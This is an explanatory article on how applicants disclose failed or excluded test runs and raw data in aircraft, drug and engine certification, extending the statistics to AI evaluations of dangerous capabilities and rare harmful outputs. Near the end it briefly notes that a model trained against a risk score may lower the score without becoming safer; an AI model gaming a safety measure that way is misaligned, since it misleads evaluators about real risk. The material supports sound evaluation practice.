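# Disclosure of anomalous test runs and raw data in safety certification

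## Test runs, raw data and who sees them

In safety certification, a public authority decides whether a product, such as an aircraft, an engine or a medicine, is safe enough to sell or operate. The company seeking approval, the applicant, usually does the testing itself and gives the authority a report. Disclosure rules determine how much of what happened during the tests the applicant must tell the authority, and how much of that anyone else gets to see. These rules matter most for runs that went wrong, because the applicant has a motive, and occasionally a good reason, to leave them out. The same problem has come up for companies that test AI systems for dangerous abilities.

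### Ten runs of one battery

Suppose a company has built an emergency battery for a small aircraft. If the generator fails, the battery has to power the cockpit instruments for at least 30 minutes. The company puts a fully charged battery on a test bench, draws the current the instruments would draw, and measures how long the battery lasts. It does this ten times, with a new battery each time, and gets 41, 43, 40, 42, 44, 12, 41, 43, 19 and 42 minutes.

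Run 6 lasts 12 minutes, which is a bad failure. The engineers take the battery apart and find nothing wrong with it. Run 9 lasts 19 minutes, but afterwards a technician discovers a second load still connected to the bench, so the battery was supplying nearly twice the intended current. She photographs the wiring and records what she found, and the company declares the run invalid under its written test procedure.

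The company could now write any of the following, and every line would be true.

| Report | Runs behind it |
|---|---|
| "In eight runs the battery lasted 42.0 minutes on average and never less than 40." | Eight, without runs 6 and 9 |
| "The average over all valid runs was 38.7 minutes, against a requirement of 30." | Nine, without run 9 |
| "Eight of nine valid runs met the requirement." | Nine, without run 9 |
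| "We started ten runs. Eight passed, one failed at 12 minutes for no known reason, and one was invalid because of a wiring mistake." | Ten |
| The same, with the voltage recordings, the bench log and the photographs | Ten |

Someone who read only the first line would fit the battery without hesitation, but after reading the fourth they would want to know much more about run 6. Averaging all ten runs does not help much either, because the result, 36.7 minutes, is comfortably above the requirement.

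A test run is one complete execution of a test procedure, from set-up to recorded result. The number of runs counted depends on this definition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar unit in its guidance for drug laboratories, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), where a reportable result comes from "one full execution" of the written method. A method may, however, define one execution as several measurements and average them. If the battery company had written its procedure that way, with three discharges to a run, discharges 4 to 6 (42, 44 and 12 minutes) would have made a single run of 32.7 minutes, which is a pass. As a safeguard, the FDA guidance says that the method must fix in advance both the number of measurements and how far they may differ. A laboratory should not use a set outside those limits, and any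 sensible limit would rule out discharges 4 to 6.

Runs 6 and 9 are both anomalous runs, meaning that their result or course departed from what the company expected, whatever the cause. A run with an ordinary result can also be anomalous, for example if the battery lasted 43 minutes and then caught fire. "Invalid run" is a narrower term for a run that a stated rule excludes from the calculation of the result. Run 9 is invalid because it has an assignable cause, meaning a documented event that explains the anomalous result. Run 6 has no assignable cause, so it stays in the calculation under the kind of rule that the FDA applies to drug laboratories.

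### Outliers and errors

An outlier is a value far from the others in its series, by a stated statistical measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a common measure in its statistics handbook. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?* starts from the quartiles: Q1 is the value a quarter of the way up the sorted list, Q3 the value three quarters of the way up, and IQ = Q3 − Q1 is the spread of the middle half. On the low side there are then two "fences":

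- lower inner fence = Q1 − 1.5 × IQ
- lower outer fence = Q1 − 3 × IQ

A value below the inner fence is a mild outlier, or an extreme one if it is also below the outer fence. For the nine valid battery runs, Q1 is 40.5 minutes and Q3 is 43, so the interquartile range is 2.5 and the fences are at 36.75 and 33 minutes. Run 6, at 12 minutes, is an extreme outlier, 21 minutes below the outer fence.

With run 9 included again, Q1 falls to 34.75, IQ grows to 8.25, and the fences drop to about 22.4 and 10 minutes. Runs 6 and 9 are now both mild outliers. Run 6 no longer looks extreme, although its result hasn't changed, because the second bad value increased the spread used to set the fences. NIST acknowledges that the definition of an outlier leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal.

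A testing error is only one possible cause of an outlier, and the FDA warns laboratories never to assume that an outlier comes from an error rather than from real variation in the product. A statistical test can measure how far a value lies from the rest, but it cannot identify the cause. The FDA therefore tells firms not to use outlier tests to discard results from chemical tests with little scatter. It is more permissive about outlier tests for biological assays, where scatter is large. It does not allow them when the purpose is to measure how much the product varies, because an outlier may then be an accurate reading of an uneven product.

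A run can be invalid without producing an outlier. If the clock on the bench had run fast, for example, an invalid run could have read 42 minutes, and the figures would not have revealed the error. Run 6 is an outlier but, as far as anyone at the company knows, not an error. It may come from the tail, the rare, extreme end of the distribution of outcomes, which here means the few batteries that die early. A safety authority cares more about the tail than about the typical battery. NIST advises trying to understand why an outlier appeared and whether similar values are likely to keep appearing before removing it.

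### What counts as raw data

Raw data are the records made during a test, before any selection, averaging or interpretation. The figure "12 minutes" is an interpretation, because someone decided from a voltage curve when the battery had stopped working as required. The raw data of run 6 are the voltage curve, the temperature log, the calibration record of the bench and the technician's notes.

For laboratory safety studies in the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023) defines raw data as the worksheets, notes and other original records needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study report, including photographs, dictated observations and the output of automatic instruments. The FDA's guidance on animal medicines, *Raw Data for Safety and Effectiveness Studies* (2025), describes raw data as the first permanent recording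 of an observation, which must be traceable to the person who made it and date from the time of the observation.

Even an original number needs context. The FDA's guidance on record-keeping in drug manufacture, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), points out that "23" means nothing without its unit, and asks firms to keep each value together with its context, including the time, the operator, the instrument and the history of changes. For run 6, a voltage curve that sags slowly would suggest weak cells, while one that drops to zero within a second would suggest a broken connection, but the summary figure is 12 minutes in either case. The FDA is similarly concerned that a printout from a laboratory instrument may omit the part of a spectrum that shows a contaminant.

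### How certification works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and its *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases of certification. The applicant first presents the project and applies. The FAA then decides which rules the design has to meet, and the applicant drafts plans that name the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will demonstrate compliance with each rule. The FAA judges whether those plans are technically sound. In the test phase, which follows a phase on readiness for manufacture, the applicant conducts ground and flight tests and must "address anomalies found during tests", while the FAA inspects the prototypes and oversees the flight tests. An applicant could in principle address an anomaly without telling the FAA much about it. If all goes well, the FAA issues a type certificate, its approval of the design, and later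 a production certificate for manufacture.

*Inspection and tests*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires each applicant to make all the inspections and tests necessary to determine compliance, and to allow the FAA to make any of its own. Normally, the applicant must show that the product conforms to its design before presenting it to the FAA for testing, and may not change the product in between. Neighbouring rules require the applicant to tell the FAA how it showed compliance and to certify in a statement that it has complied. The applicant is entitled to the certificate if it submits the design, test reports and calculations, and if the FAA finds that the product meets the requirements and has no feature that makes it unsafe.

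The FAA and aviation industry's joint guide to product certification puts full legal responsibility for compliance on the applicant. Similarly, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* requires the applicant to make all the flight tests that the Authority finds necessary.

So approval depends on the authority's judgement of evidence that the applicant mostly produced. This arrangement is practical, because the applicant has the prototype, the test benches and the engineers who know the design. But it also means that the applicant, who has the most to lose from run 6, writes it up.

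### Four levels of disclosure

"Disclosing" a test run can mean at least four things.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the applicant keeps the record. For drug manufacturing, the FDA insists that retained records contain all data, "including obvious errors and failing, passing, and suspect data". When a firm has good grounds to invalidate a result, it keeps the original figures on file along with the investigation that justifies excluding them. Instruments should save data after each step instead of at the end of a series. An audit trail, which is a time-stamped computer log of all data created, changed or deleted, should also include aborted measurements.

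FDA inspectors may read and copy any record that the manufacturing rules require, including e-mails. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if a laboratory refuses inspection, the FDA will not consider its safety study in support of an application. The applicant must still submit any results it was otherwise required to submit, so a company cannot conceal a bad study by refusing inspection. However, inspectors have limited time and need to know that there is something to look for.

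At the next level up, a company declares that the record exists. The battery company would tell the authority that it started ten runs, without necessarily giving the details of any. The natural way to do this is to keep a run register, a list of all runs started that nobody can remove a run from later. It has to list starts because a run that an engineer breaks off after five minutes never becomes a complete test run, so a count of results would omit it. Competitors could learn little of use from the register, but anyone who compares it with a report on eight runs will ask about the other two.

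At the third level the applicant gives the record to the authority, and it matters a great deal whether that record is a summary or the raw data. When the FDA reviews animal medicines, its reviewers use raw data to check that the final report is accurate, that the study followed its stated standards, and that the data are of good quality. The FDA asks for only some of the raw data, selected by risk. It recommends that companies discuss the selection beforehand, and may request more if questions come up during review. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but they can only raise questions about what they have been able to notice.

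The fourth level is publication, which lets outsiders repeat the analysis and catch what the authority missed, at some risk to trade secrets and, in medicine, to patients' privacy. Gated access falls between the third and fourth levels and opens records only to named, vetted readers, under conditions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) recommends gated access for records of AI tests, because developers object to full release over secrecy and privacy, and because published test material can contaminate later tests.

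Data from one test campaign can be at several levels at once. The battery company might publish the average, give the authority a table of nine runs, and keep the voltage curves in its archive. A higher level does not guarantee the lower ones, since a company can publish an average and delete the measurements behind it.

### During testing or at the application

The timing of disclosure is separate from its level. An applicant may report run 6 on the day it happens, with four runs still to go, or months later in the file that accompanies the application. US aviation rules also set a point in between, requiring the applicant to give the FAA a report of its own flight tests before the official flight tests begin. For large aircraft, the test pilot must sign the report. ARSA (2025), a trade association of aircraft repair stations, reproduces the rule in its training material.

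After an early report, the authority can still ask the company to keep the failed battery or to change the remaining runs to probe the failure. Similarly, the FDA tells laboratories to start investigating before they discard the tested material, because they need the same material to check whether an instrument or a handling mistake was to blame. But early reports are often wrong. Run 9 also looked like a failed battery on the day, and the company would have had to correct an early report once the technician found the second load.

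Some of the strictest deadlines apply only after approval. A drug maker must alert the FDA within three working days if a distributed batch fails its specification. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), makers of certain aircraft approved for routes far from any airport must report in-flight engine shutdowns once the aircraft are in service. Neither duty would have covered run 6, because the battery was still in bench testing.

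### The counterpart in AI testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network without human help. Its most important raw data are transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the system received, wrote and did in one run. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a full transcript contains the system's starting instructions and tools, each intermediate output and action with the environment's response, the answer the system submitted, and the grader's criteria and decision.

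## What averages and clean records can hide

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose a company tests 300 batteries and all of them pass. Some batteries of this type may still fail. If one in a thousand does, the company has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests. If one in ten did, the tests would almost certainly have shown a failure. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is called the 95% upper limit. Statisticians usually set it at the rate where 300 tests would produce no failures only 5% of the time.

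The derivation is short. If each run fails with probability p, a single run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good for n above about 30 and works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For n = 300, the limit is 0.99%, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 battery in 100 fails.

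If one of the 300 batteries fails, the calculation has to count records with exactly one failure as well as clean ones:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

For n = 300 the solution is about 1.6%. A company that quietly dropped the failed run would have 299 clean runs and a limit of 1.0% again, more than a third lower. If it reported the failure, it would have to test another 173 batteries without a failure to get back to 1.0%. Dropping the run would barely change the average, because one 12-minute battery among 299 that last 42 minutes lowers the mean by a tenth of a minute.

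The limits are much higher for the ten batteries in the earlier example. Eight passes in eight runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, and putting run 6 back raises the limit to 43%.

### Testing until something passes

A company can also get a good record by repeating a test until the item passes. Suppose a defective item has a 30% chance of passing each test, perhaps because the fault comes and goes. It fails five tests in a row with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so it has about an 83% chance of passing at least once. With ten tests, that chance rises to about 97%. In general, an item that passes each test with probability q passes at least once in k tests with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

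The same formula applies to whole test campaigns. A battery type with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the company abandons each campaign at the first failure, starts again, and reports only a campaign with no failures, it has about an even chance of getting one within 14 attempts. The report could give every test result accurately, but its claim of 95% confidence would be worthless. An authority could discover the abandoned campaigns from a run register, but would be unlikely to detect them from the 300 results alone.

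### One failure in a billion hours

Some products have to be far more reliable than 300 runs could show. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known requirement, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. They point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of its many critical systems.

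If each hour counts as a run, the applicant would need about three billion failure-free hours under the 3/n rule, or 340,000 years on one test bench. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. They calculated that the expected wait for the first failure would be over a million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten test units.

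Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by examining how well a failure-free period predicts future reliability. They show that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. A more optimistic estimate has to be based on something other than the test.

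One possible source is the maker's history. But if a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, the same kind of calculation puts the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure would still be one in twelve, far above one in a billion.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They generously assumed that this trend would continue indefinitely, and found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet their requirement. The remaining bugs appear less and less often, so just waiting for the 23rd to appear would take hundreds of thousands of years.

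There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and a bench can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing can reach the billion-hour range in 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. A flight-control computer is a harder case because it receives ten or more inputs a second. For such systems, an authority has to rely partly on evidence about the design, and test results can refute a claim of extreme reliability much more easily than they can support one.

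### Scoring repeated AI runs

An AI system can get a different result each time it repeats a task, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Evaluators therefore run each task several times, and there are three common ways to turn the results into a score:

- Mean success is the share of all runs that succeed.
- At least one success in k, often written pass@k, is the share of tasks that the system solves at least once in k runs.
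- Success in all k, often written pass^k, is the share of tasks that it solves every time in k runs.

Suppose an evaluator gives a system four tasks that involve breaking into a computer, runs each five times, and records 5, 3, 1 and 0 successes. The system succeeded in 9 of 20 runs (45%). It solved three of the four tasks at least once (75%) and one task every time (25%). For k = 2, meaning two runs per task, the evaluator can look at all ten pairs of runs for each task. On the task with three successes, nine of the ten pairs contain at least one success and three contain two. Averaged over the four tasks, 57.5% of pairs contain at least one success and 32.5% contain two.

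| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| At least one success in k | 45% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Success in all k | 45% | 32.5% | 25% |

A developer could report 25% or 75% for this system without fabricating data, so a score is hard to interpret without its definition and k. For a dangerous capability, the relevant score is usually at least one success in k, because an attacker who fails can often try again. That score is also very sensitive to missing runs. If the developer leaves out the single success on the third task, mean success falls only from 45% to 42%, but the share of tasks solved at least once falls from 75% to 50%.

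Success in all k runs suits products that have to work every time, but one faulty run is enough to fail a task. Kirgis and colleagues examined the records of AI agents on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline help desk, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated the agents' success in all five runs by nearly 50%. Changing k also doesn't separate minor failures from serious ones. They point out that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code.

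Five runs are also far too few to find rare behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, all small by current standards. They took one answer per request with randomness switched off, then sampled 10,000 answers per request with it on. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

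| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the answers counted as harmful may be errors by the judge, which scored over three million answers per model. But the increase is large for every model, and the models' safety ranking also depends on the number of samples. The larger Llama model looked safer than Qwen with few samples per request, but less safe beyond about 1,000.

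Whether such rare answers matter depends on how much people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure probability per query. A developer with a clean record over a million runs can claim a failure rate below 3 in a million. At a billion queries a day, that rate still allows up to 3,000 failures.

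### Forecasting from the largest values

A developer who can measure how close each test came to failure can estimate the risk of failure before one occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict how a model would respond to the most dangerous queries it receives in large-scale use. The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

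1. Put m test queries to the model and find the elicitation probability p of each, meaning the chance that the model gives the harmful output in question. This may be one in a million for a query that the model refused every time anyone tried it.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p and puts very small and fairly large probabilities on one usable scale.
3. Rank the queries by score. For each of the ten highest, estimate the share of all queries that would score at least as high, which is about 1/(m + 1) for the top query, 2/(m + 1) for the next, and so on.
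4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. Read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption that theory partly supports. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values of big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this plot.

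In an invented example with 999 test queries, the highest-scoring query represents one in 1,000 and the tenth-highest represents one in 100. The fitted line gives scores of −1.9 and −2.6 at those two points, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.7 to the score. Extending the line gives the forecast for rarer queries.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.6 | 0.00014% |
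| 1,000 (tested) | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

No query in the test had much more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliciting the harmful output, but the forecast based on those results is that the worst query in 100,000 would have about a one-in-five chance.

Nobody could make this forecast from the mean. Suppose two models each have a mean elicitation probability of 0.01% over 1,000 test queries. For the first, every query has a probability of 0.01%. For the second, one query has a probability of 10% and the other 999 have a probability near zero. If 100,000 similar queries follow, the mean correctly predicts about ten failures for either model. But about a hundred of the queries sent to the second model would each have a 10% chance of producing a failure, and an attacker who found one of them would need only about ten tries.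 To see the difference, an outside analyst needs the individual values, or at least the highest ones and the number of queries tested.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries, fitted the line on between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts made from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

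A factor of 50 is a large error for a safety case. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, to save computing time. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of their requests 25 times each, estimated the risk of every version, and used 30% of the versions to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would have put rewordings of the same requests in both.

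Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the straight-line method to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The prompts came from real users and had been marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen because the error was large.

They trace the error to three sources. Random scatter in the top few scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of query missing from the test set always makes it too low. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were specially built attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, so its scores could not show that such attacks existed, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually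 contained at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its tail is easier to forecast, which worked on small models. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations depend on independent runs, fixed conditions and representative inputs.

Runs are not independent if they tend to fail together. Suppose the 300 batteries come from 30 production batches, and the batteries in a batch either all work or all fail. The company then has 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. If an AI system answers the same prompt 300 times with the randomness switched off, the answers count as one result. Programs written separately can also fail together. Engineers sometimes have two teams write the same program, hoping that both versions will almost never fail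 at once, but Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments this improved reliability much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

If the company repairs a fault after run 200, only the last 100 runs are evidence about the product it wants to sell, and if they are clean the limit is 3%. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that the earlier runs can be counted as well because a repair can only help. A bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and the only way they see to rule this out is a long period of failure-free running afterwards.

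Representative inputs are probably the hardest condition to meet for AI systems. The 3/n limit applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and small differences can matter a great deal. When Angell and colleagues reworded one harmful request to Phi-4 without changing its meaning, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer could have run the original wording a million times and truthfully reported no harmful answers.

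## When a test run may be left out

Some runs should be left out, such as run 9, the battery test with the wiring mistake. A good rule lets the company exclude that run without making it easy to exclude run 6, the unexplained failure, as well. Existing rules differ mainly in how much proof they require and in whether the authority still learns of the excluded run.

### A failed test in a drug laboratory

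The FDA's guidance sets out a detailed procedure for out-of-specification results, which are results outside the limits in the drug's application, an official standard or the manufacturer's own rules. The guidance is not legally binding, but it interprets binding regulations, including one that requires the company to investigate such results and another that requires it to reject finished drugs that fail their specifications.

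Take a tablet that must contain between 90 and 110 percent of the labelled amount of its active ingredient, and suppose a test gives 89. The laboratory then goes through these steps:

1. The analyst keeps the tested solution and informs a supervisor.
2. The supervisor looks for a laboratory error, without assuming that there was one. This means going over the method with the analyst and checking the raw data, the calculation, the instrument and the reference standards. The laboratory may also put the same solution through the instrument again, to see whether a passing fault caused the result.
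3. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, the result is invalid and a retest replaces it. If not, the company's quality unit opens a full investigation, which covers the production and sampling records and asks whether the problem has occurred before.
4. As part of that investigation, the laboratory may retest the original sample, up to a maximum number of times that it fixed in writing beforehand. Often a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, should do the retests. If the results are still unsatisfactory at the end, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.
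5. The quality unit receives all the results, passing and failing, and decides whether to release the batch.

A laboratory may repeat a test only up to a fixed maximum number of times, and it may not change that maximum once results come in. This stops it from repeating the test until the batch passes. A company could also get a better figure by drawing a fresh sample from the batch, so it may do this only with evidence that the first sample did not represent the batch, for instance because it was badly prepared.

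A company may invalidate a result only if it can show an assignable cause, such as the second load in run 9. If the investigation traces the result to the product, the result counts, the company should reject the batch, and it must check other batches that may have the same fault. Many investigations find neither kind of cause, and the company then gives the result "full consideration" in its decision.

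The guidance also covers errors the analyst notices before there is a result. An analyst who spills some of the sample should record the spill at once and not finish the test just to see the result. If she finished it, she could keep the result unless it was bad, and then blame the spill.

The weakness of this procedure is that a bad result triggers it. A laboratory error that turns a failing 89 into a passing 95 will usually go unnoticed, so even honest laboratories will tend to find more reasons to exclude failures than passes. The FDA partly corrects for this by saying that when a check with a reference standard shows that an instrument was malfunctioning, the laboratory should set aside all the data from the suspect period, both good and bad. The FDA also says that laboratory errors should be relatively rare, so a company that often blames them is admitting to poor training, bad equipment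 or careless work.

### Averages and unexplained results

The FDA gives three examples of what can follow a first result below 90. The averages include the first result.

| First result | Retests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 90, 91 | 90 |
| 80 | 85, 105 | 90 |
| 89.5 | 99.0, 98.9, 99.0, 99.1, 98.8, 99.1, 99.0 | 97.8 |

In the first example the average meets the specification, but the retests are so close to the failing result of 89 that they tend to confirm it. If all three values lie within the method's normal scatter, the passing values are no more likely to be right than the failing one. The FDA advises companies in that position to treat the average as a failure.

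The second set has the same average, but its standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is about 13 instead of 1. According to the FDA, these results do not confirm the 80, but they may not be reliable at all. (The 85 is also a failure.) In both cases, the FDA tells the company to judge the individual results and ignore the average.

In the third example, the company might release the batch. The laboratory check found no error, the production records show nothing unusual, the process has a good history, and the other tests on the batch agree with the retests. The quality unit could then conclude that the 89.5 result did not reflect the batch's true quality.

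The seven retests have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the first result, 89.5, lies nearly 90 standard deviations below their average. Ordinary scatter can't produce that. Something happened either to the test or to that portion of the sample, and nobody knows which. An outlier test would flag the value but not explain it, so the case for release has to come from the investigation.

The 89.5 result also stays on file. If an outside laboratory did the testing and found no cause for that result, it should list every result on the certificate it sends the drug company. A company can therefore override a result, with reasons, and still keep it visible to others.

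### The Barr case

The FDA's refusal to let outlier tests invalidate chemical results goes back to a lawsuit against Barr Laboratories, which made generic drugs in New Jersey and New York. FDA inspectors criticised the company's testing in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and the government sued. In February 1993, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey had to decide what some rather vague regulations required.

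The government and Barr disagreed about what counted as a failure. The government treated any result outside the limits as a batch failure, and its expert was prepared to fail a batch over one bad tablet in a million tested. Barr counted a result as a failure only after further tests had confirmed it. Wolin called the government's approach extreme. He distinguished laboratory errors from production errors, such as a worker adding the wrong amount of an ingredient, and from process faults, such as too short a mixing time. Only production errors and process faults were product failures, but a company had to investigate every result outside the limits to find out which kind of problem it had.

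He was just as critical of Barr's procedure for chemical tests. When the laboratory check was inconclusive, two other analysts each retested the sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results also passed, Barr released the batch. Barr would therefore have released a batch with a failing first result of 89 and two passing retests of 91, because the average, 90.3, also passed. Barr's own statistician, Sanford Bolton, rejected the procedure on the witness stand.

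A rough calculation supports him. If the true content of a batch is just under 90 percent, each test has a nearly 50% chance of passing. Two retests in a row then pass almost 25% of the time, and seven in a row less than 1% of the time. Wolin did not fix a number of retests, but held that it depends on the type of test, the history of the product and the other results for the batch, and that the company must set a stopping point in advance.

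Wolin's legal reasoning on outliers was weak. The United States Pharmacopeia, the official compendium of drug standards, expressly allowed outlier tests for biological and antibiotic assays but didn't mention chemical ones. Wolin took this omission to mean that outlier tests were prohibited for chemical assays. He had a stronger scientific argument, which was that biological assays depend on living organisms, so their results vary much more than those of chemical assays.

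The District Court also ruled on missing data in the studies of past production that Barr used to show that its manufacturing processes worked. Barr had previously dropped failing first results whenever the retests passed. Wolin allowed it to exclude only results that an investigation had traced to an analyst's or operator's error. Barr had to keep a result if successful retests were the only reason to doubt it. Wolin presumed that whole batches should be included, and Barr had to document the reason for every gap in the chronological series, which comes close to requiring a run register.

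Wolin found that Barr had violated manufacturing rules and granted an injunction. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that Barr had a year to complete its validation studies. Under a later consent order, also reported by Pink Sheet, Barr had to send out-of-specification results to the FDA for two years after the FDA approved a product's validation. The deadline was three working days after Barr determined the cause or 30 days after the result, whichever came first. The order covered results with no known cause but exempted clearly documented laboratory errors.

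### Is it just random variation?

Some people in the industry thought that the courts and the FDA had misunderstood statistics. *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007), an article in a biopharmaceutical trade journal, notes that all measurements vary. If a company sets its limits two standard deviations either side of the average, about 5% of results will fall outside them even when nothing is wrong, so a laboratory that runs 1,000 such tests a year would have to open about 50 unnecessary investigations. The article argues that the laboratory should be free to retest first and investigate only if the failure persists. Otherwise, it argues, staff will want to simplify the investigation by blaming a laboratory error, the abuse the rules were meant to stop.

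The article is also scathing about Wolin's ruling on outliers, which it compares to banning geometry from pharmaceutical calculations because the Pharmacopeia doesn't mention it. It seems unfair to him, though, when it says that he required seven passing results to overcome one failure, a rule that several companies then adopted. In the opinion, the figure appears in a footnote about an inspector's testimony that seven passes out of eight might possibly be enough, and Wolin rejected inflexible retesting rules.

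The 5% figure depends on where the company sets its limits. With a target of 100, limits of 90 and 110, and a standard deviation of 2, the limits are five standard deviations from the target, and fewer than one test in a million would fail by chance. The article says it covers stable processes in which out-of-specification results are rare, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of one in twenty. A company that does see that rate has probably set limits that its process or test method can't meet, and it should find out whether it has.

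The FDA does not treat every stray result as a defect either. It requires an investigation, and the batch with the 89.5 result may still go on sale. The objection would be much stronger against the government's position in the Barr case. Wolin rejected that position partly because it left no room for scientific judgement.

More importantly, random variation is no reason to delete a result. If scatter produced the 89, it is as good an estimate as the 91 and should be reported beside it. The article also says that a passing retest is no more valid than the failure before it, and it condemns companies that accept the first pass they get. The remaining disagreement is about the cost of investigating and whether to do it before retesting. The FDA wants the investigation first, while the tested material still exists. For a single failure, Wolin asked only for an informal review by the analyst and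 a supervisor, which seems a modest burden.

### Reporting invalid runs to the authority

Drug companies keep most of their excluded results in their own files, where an inspector may not find them. US rules on engine emissions instead require applicants to report excluded results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the application itself.

For snowmobiles and off-road motorcycles, the Code of Federal Regulations' *What must I include in my application?* (40 CFR 1051.205) requires the maker to report every test result for a regulated pollutant, including results from invalid tests and from tests that did not follow the official procedure. The EPA may ask for more information to confirm that the tests were valid.

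The rule is less strict for small petrol engines, such as those in snowthrowers. Under 40 CFR 1054.205 (Code of Federal Regulations, *What are the general requirements for obtaining a certificate of conformity?*, 2023), the maker must report all valid results and indicate whether there are any others from the same test engine. The EPA may then demand the others.

Under the snowmobile rule, the battery company would send ten results, with run 9 marked invalid. Under the small-engine rule, it would send nine and declare that more exist. Run 6 is valid, so it would appear either way. But if the company wrongly labeled run 6 invalid, the authority would still see the 12 minutes under the snowmobile rule and could ask why. Under the small-engine rule, it would first have to decide that the missing results were worth requesting.

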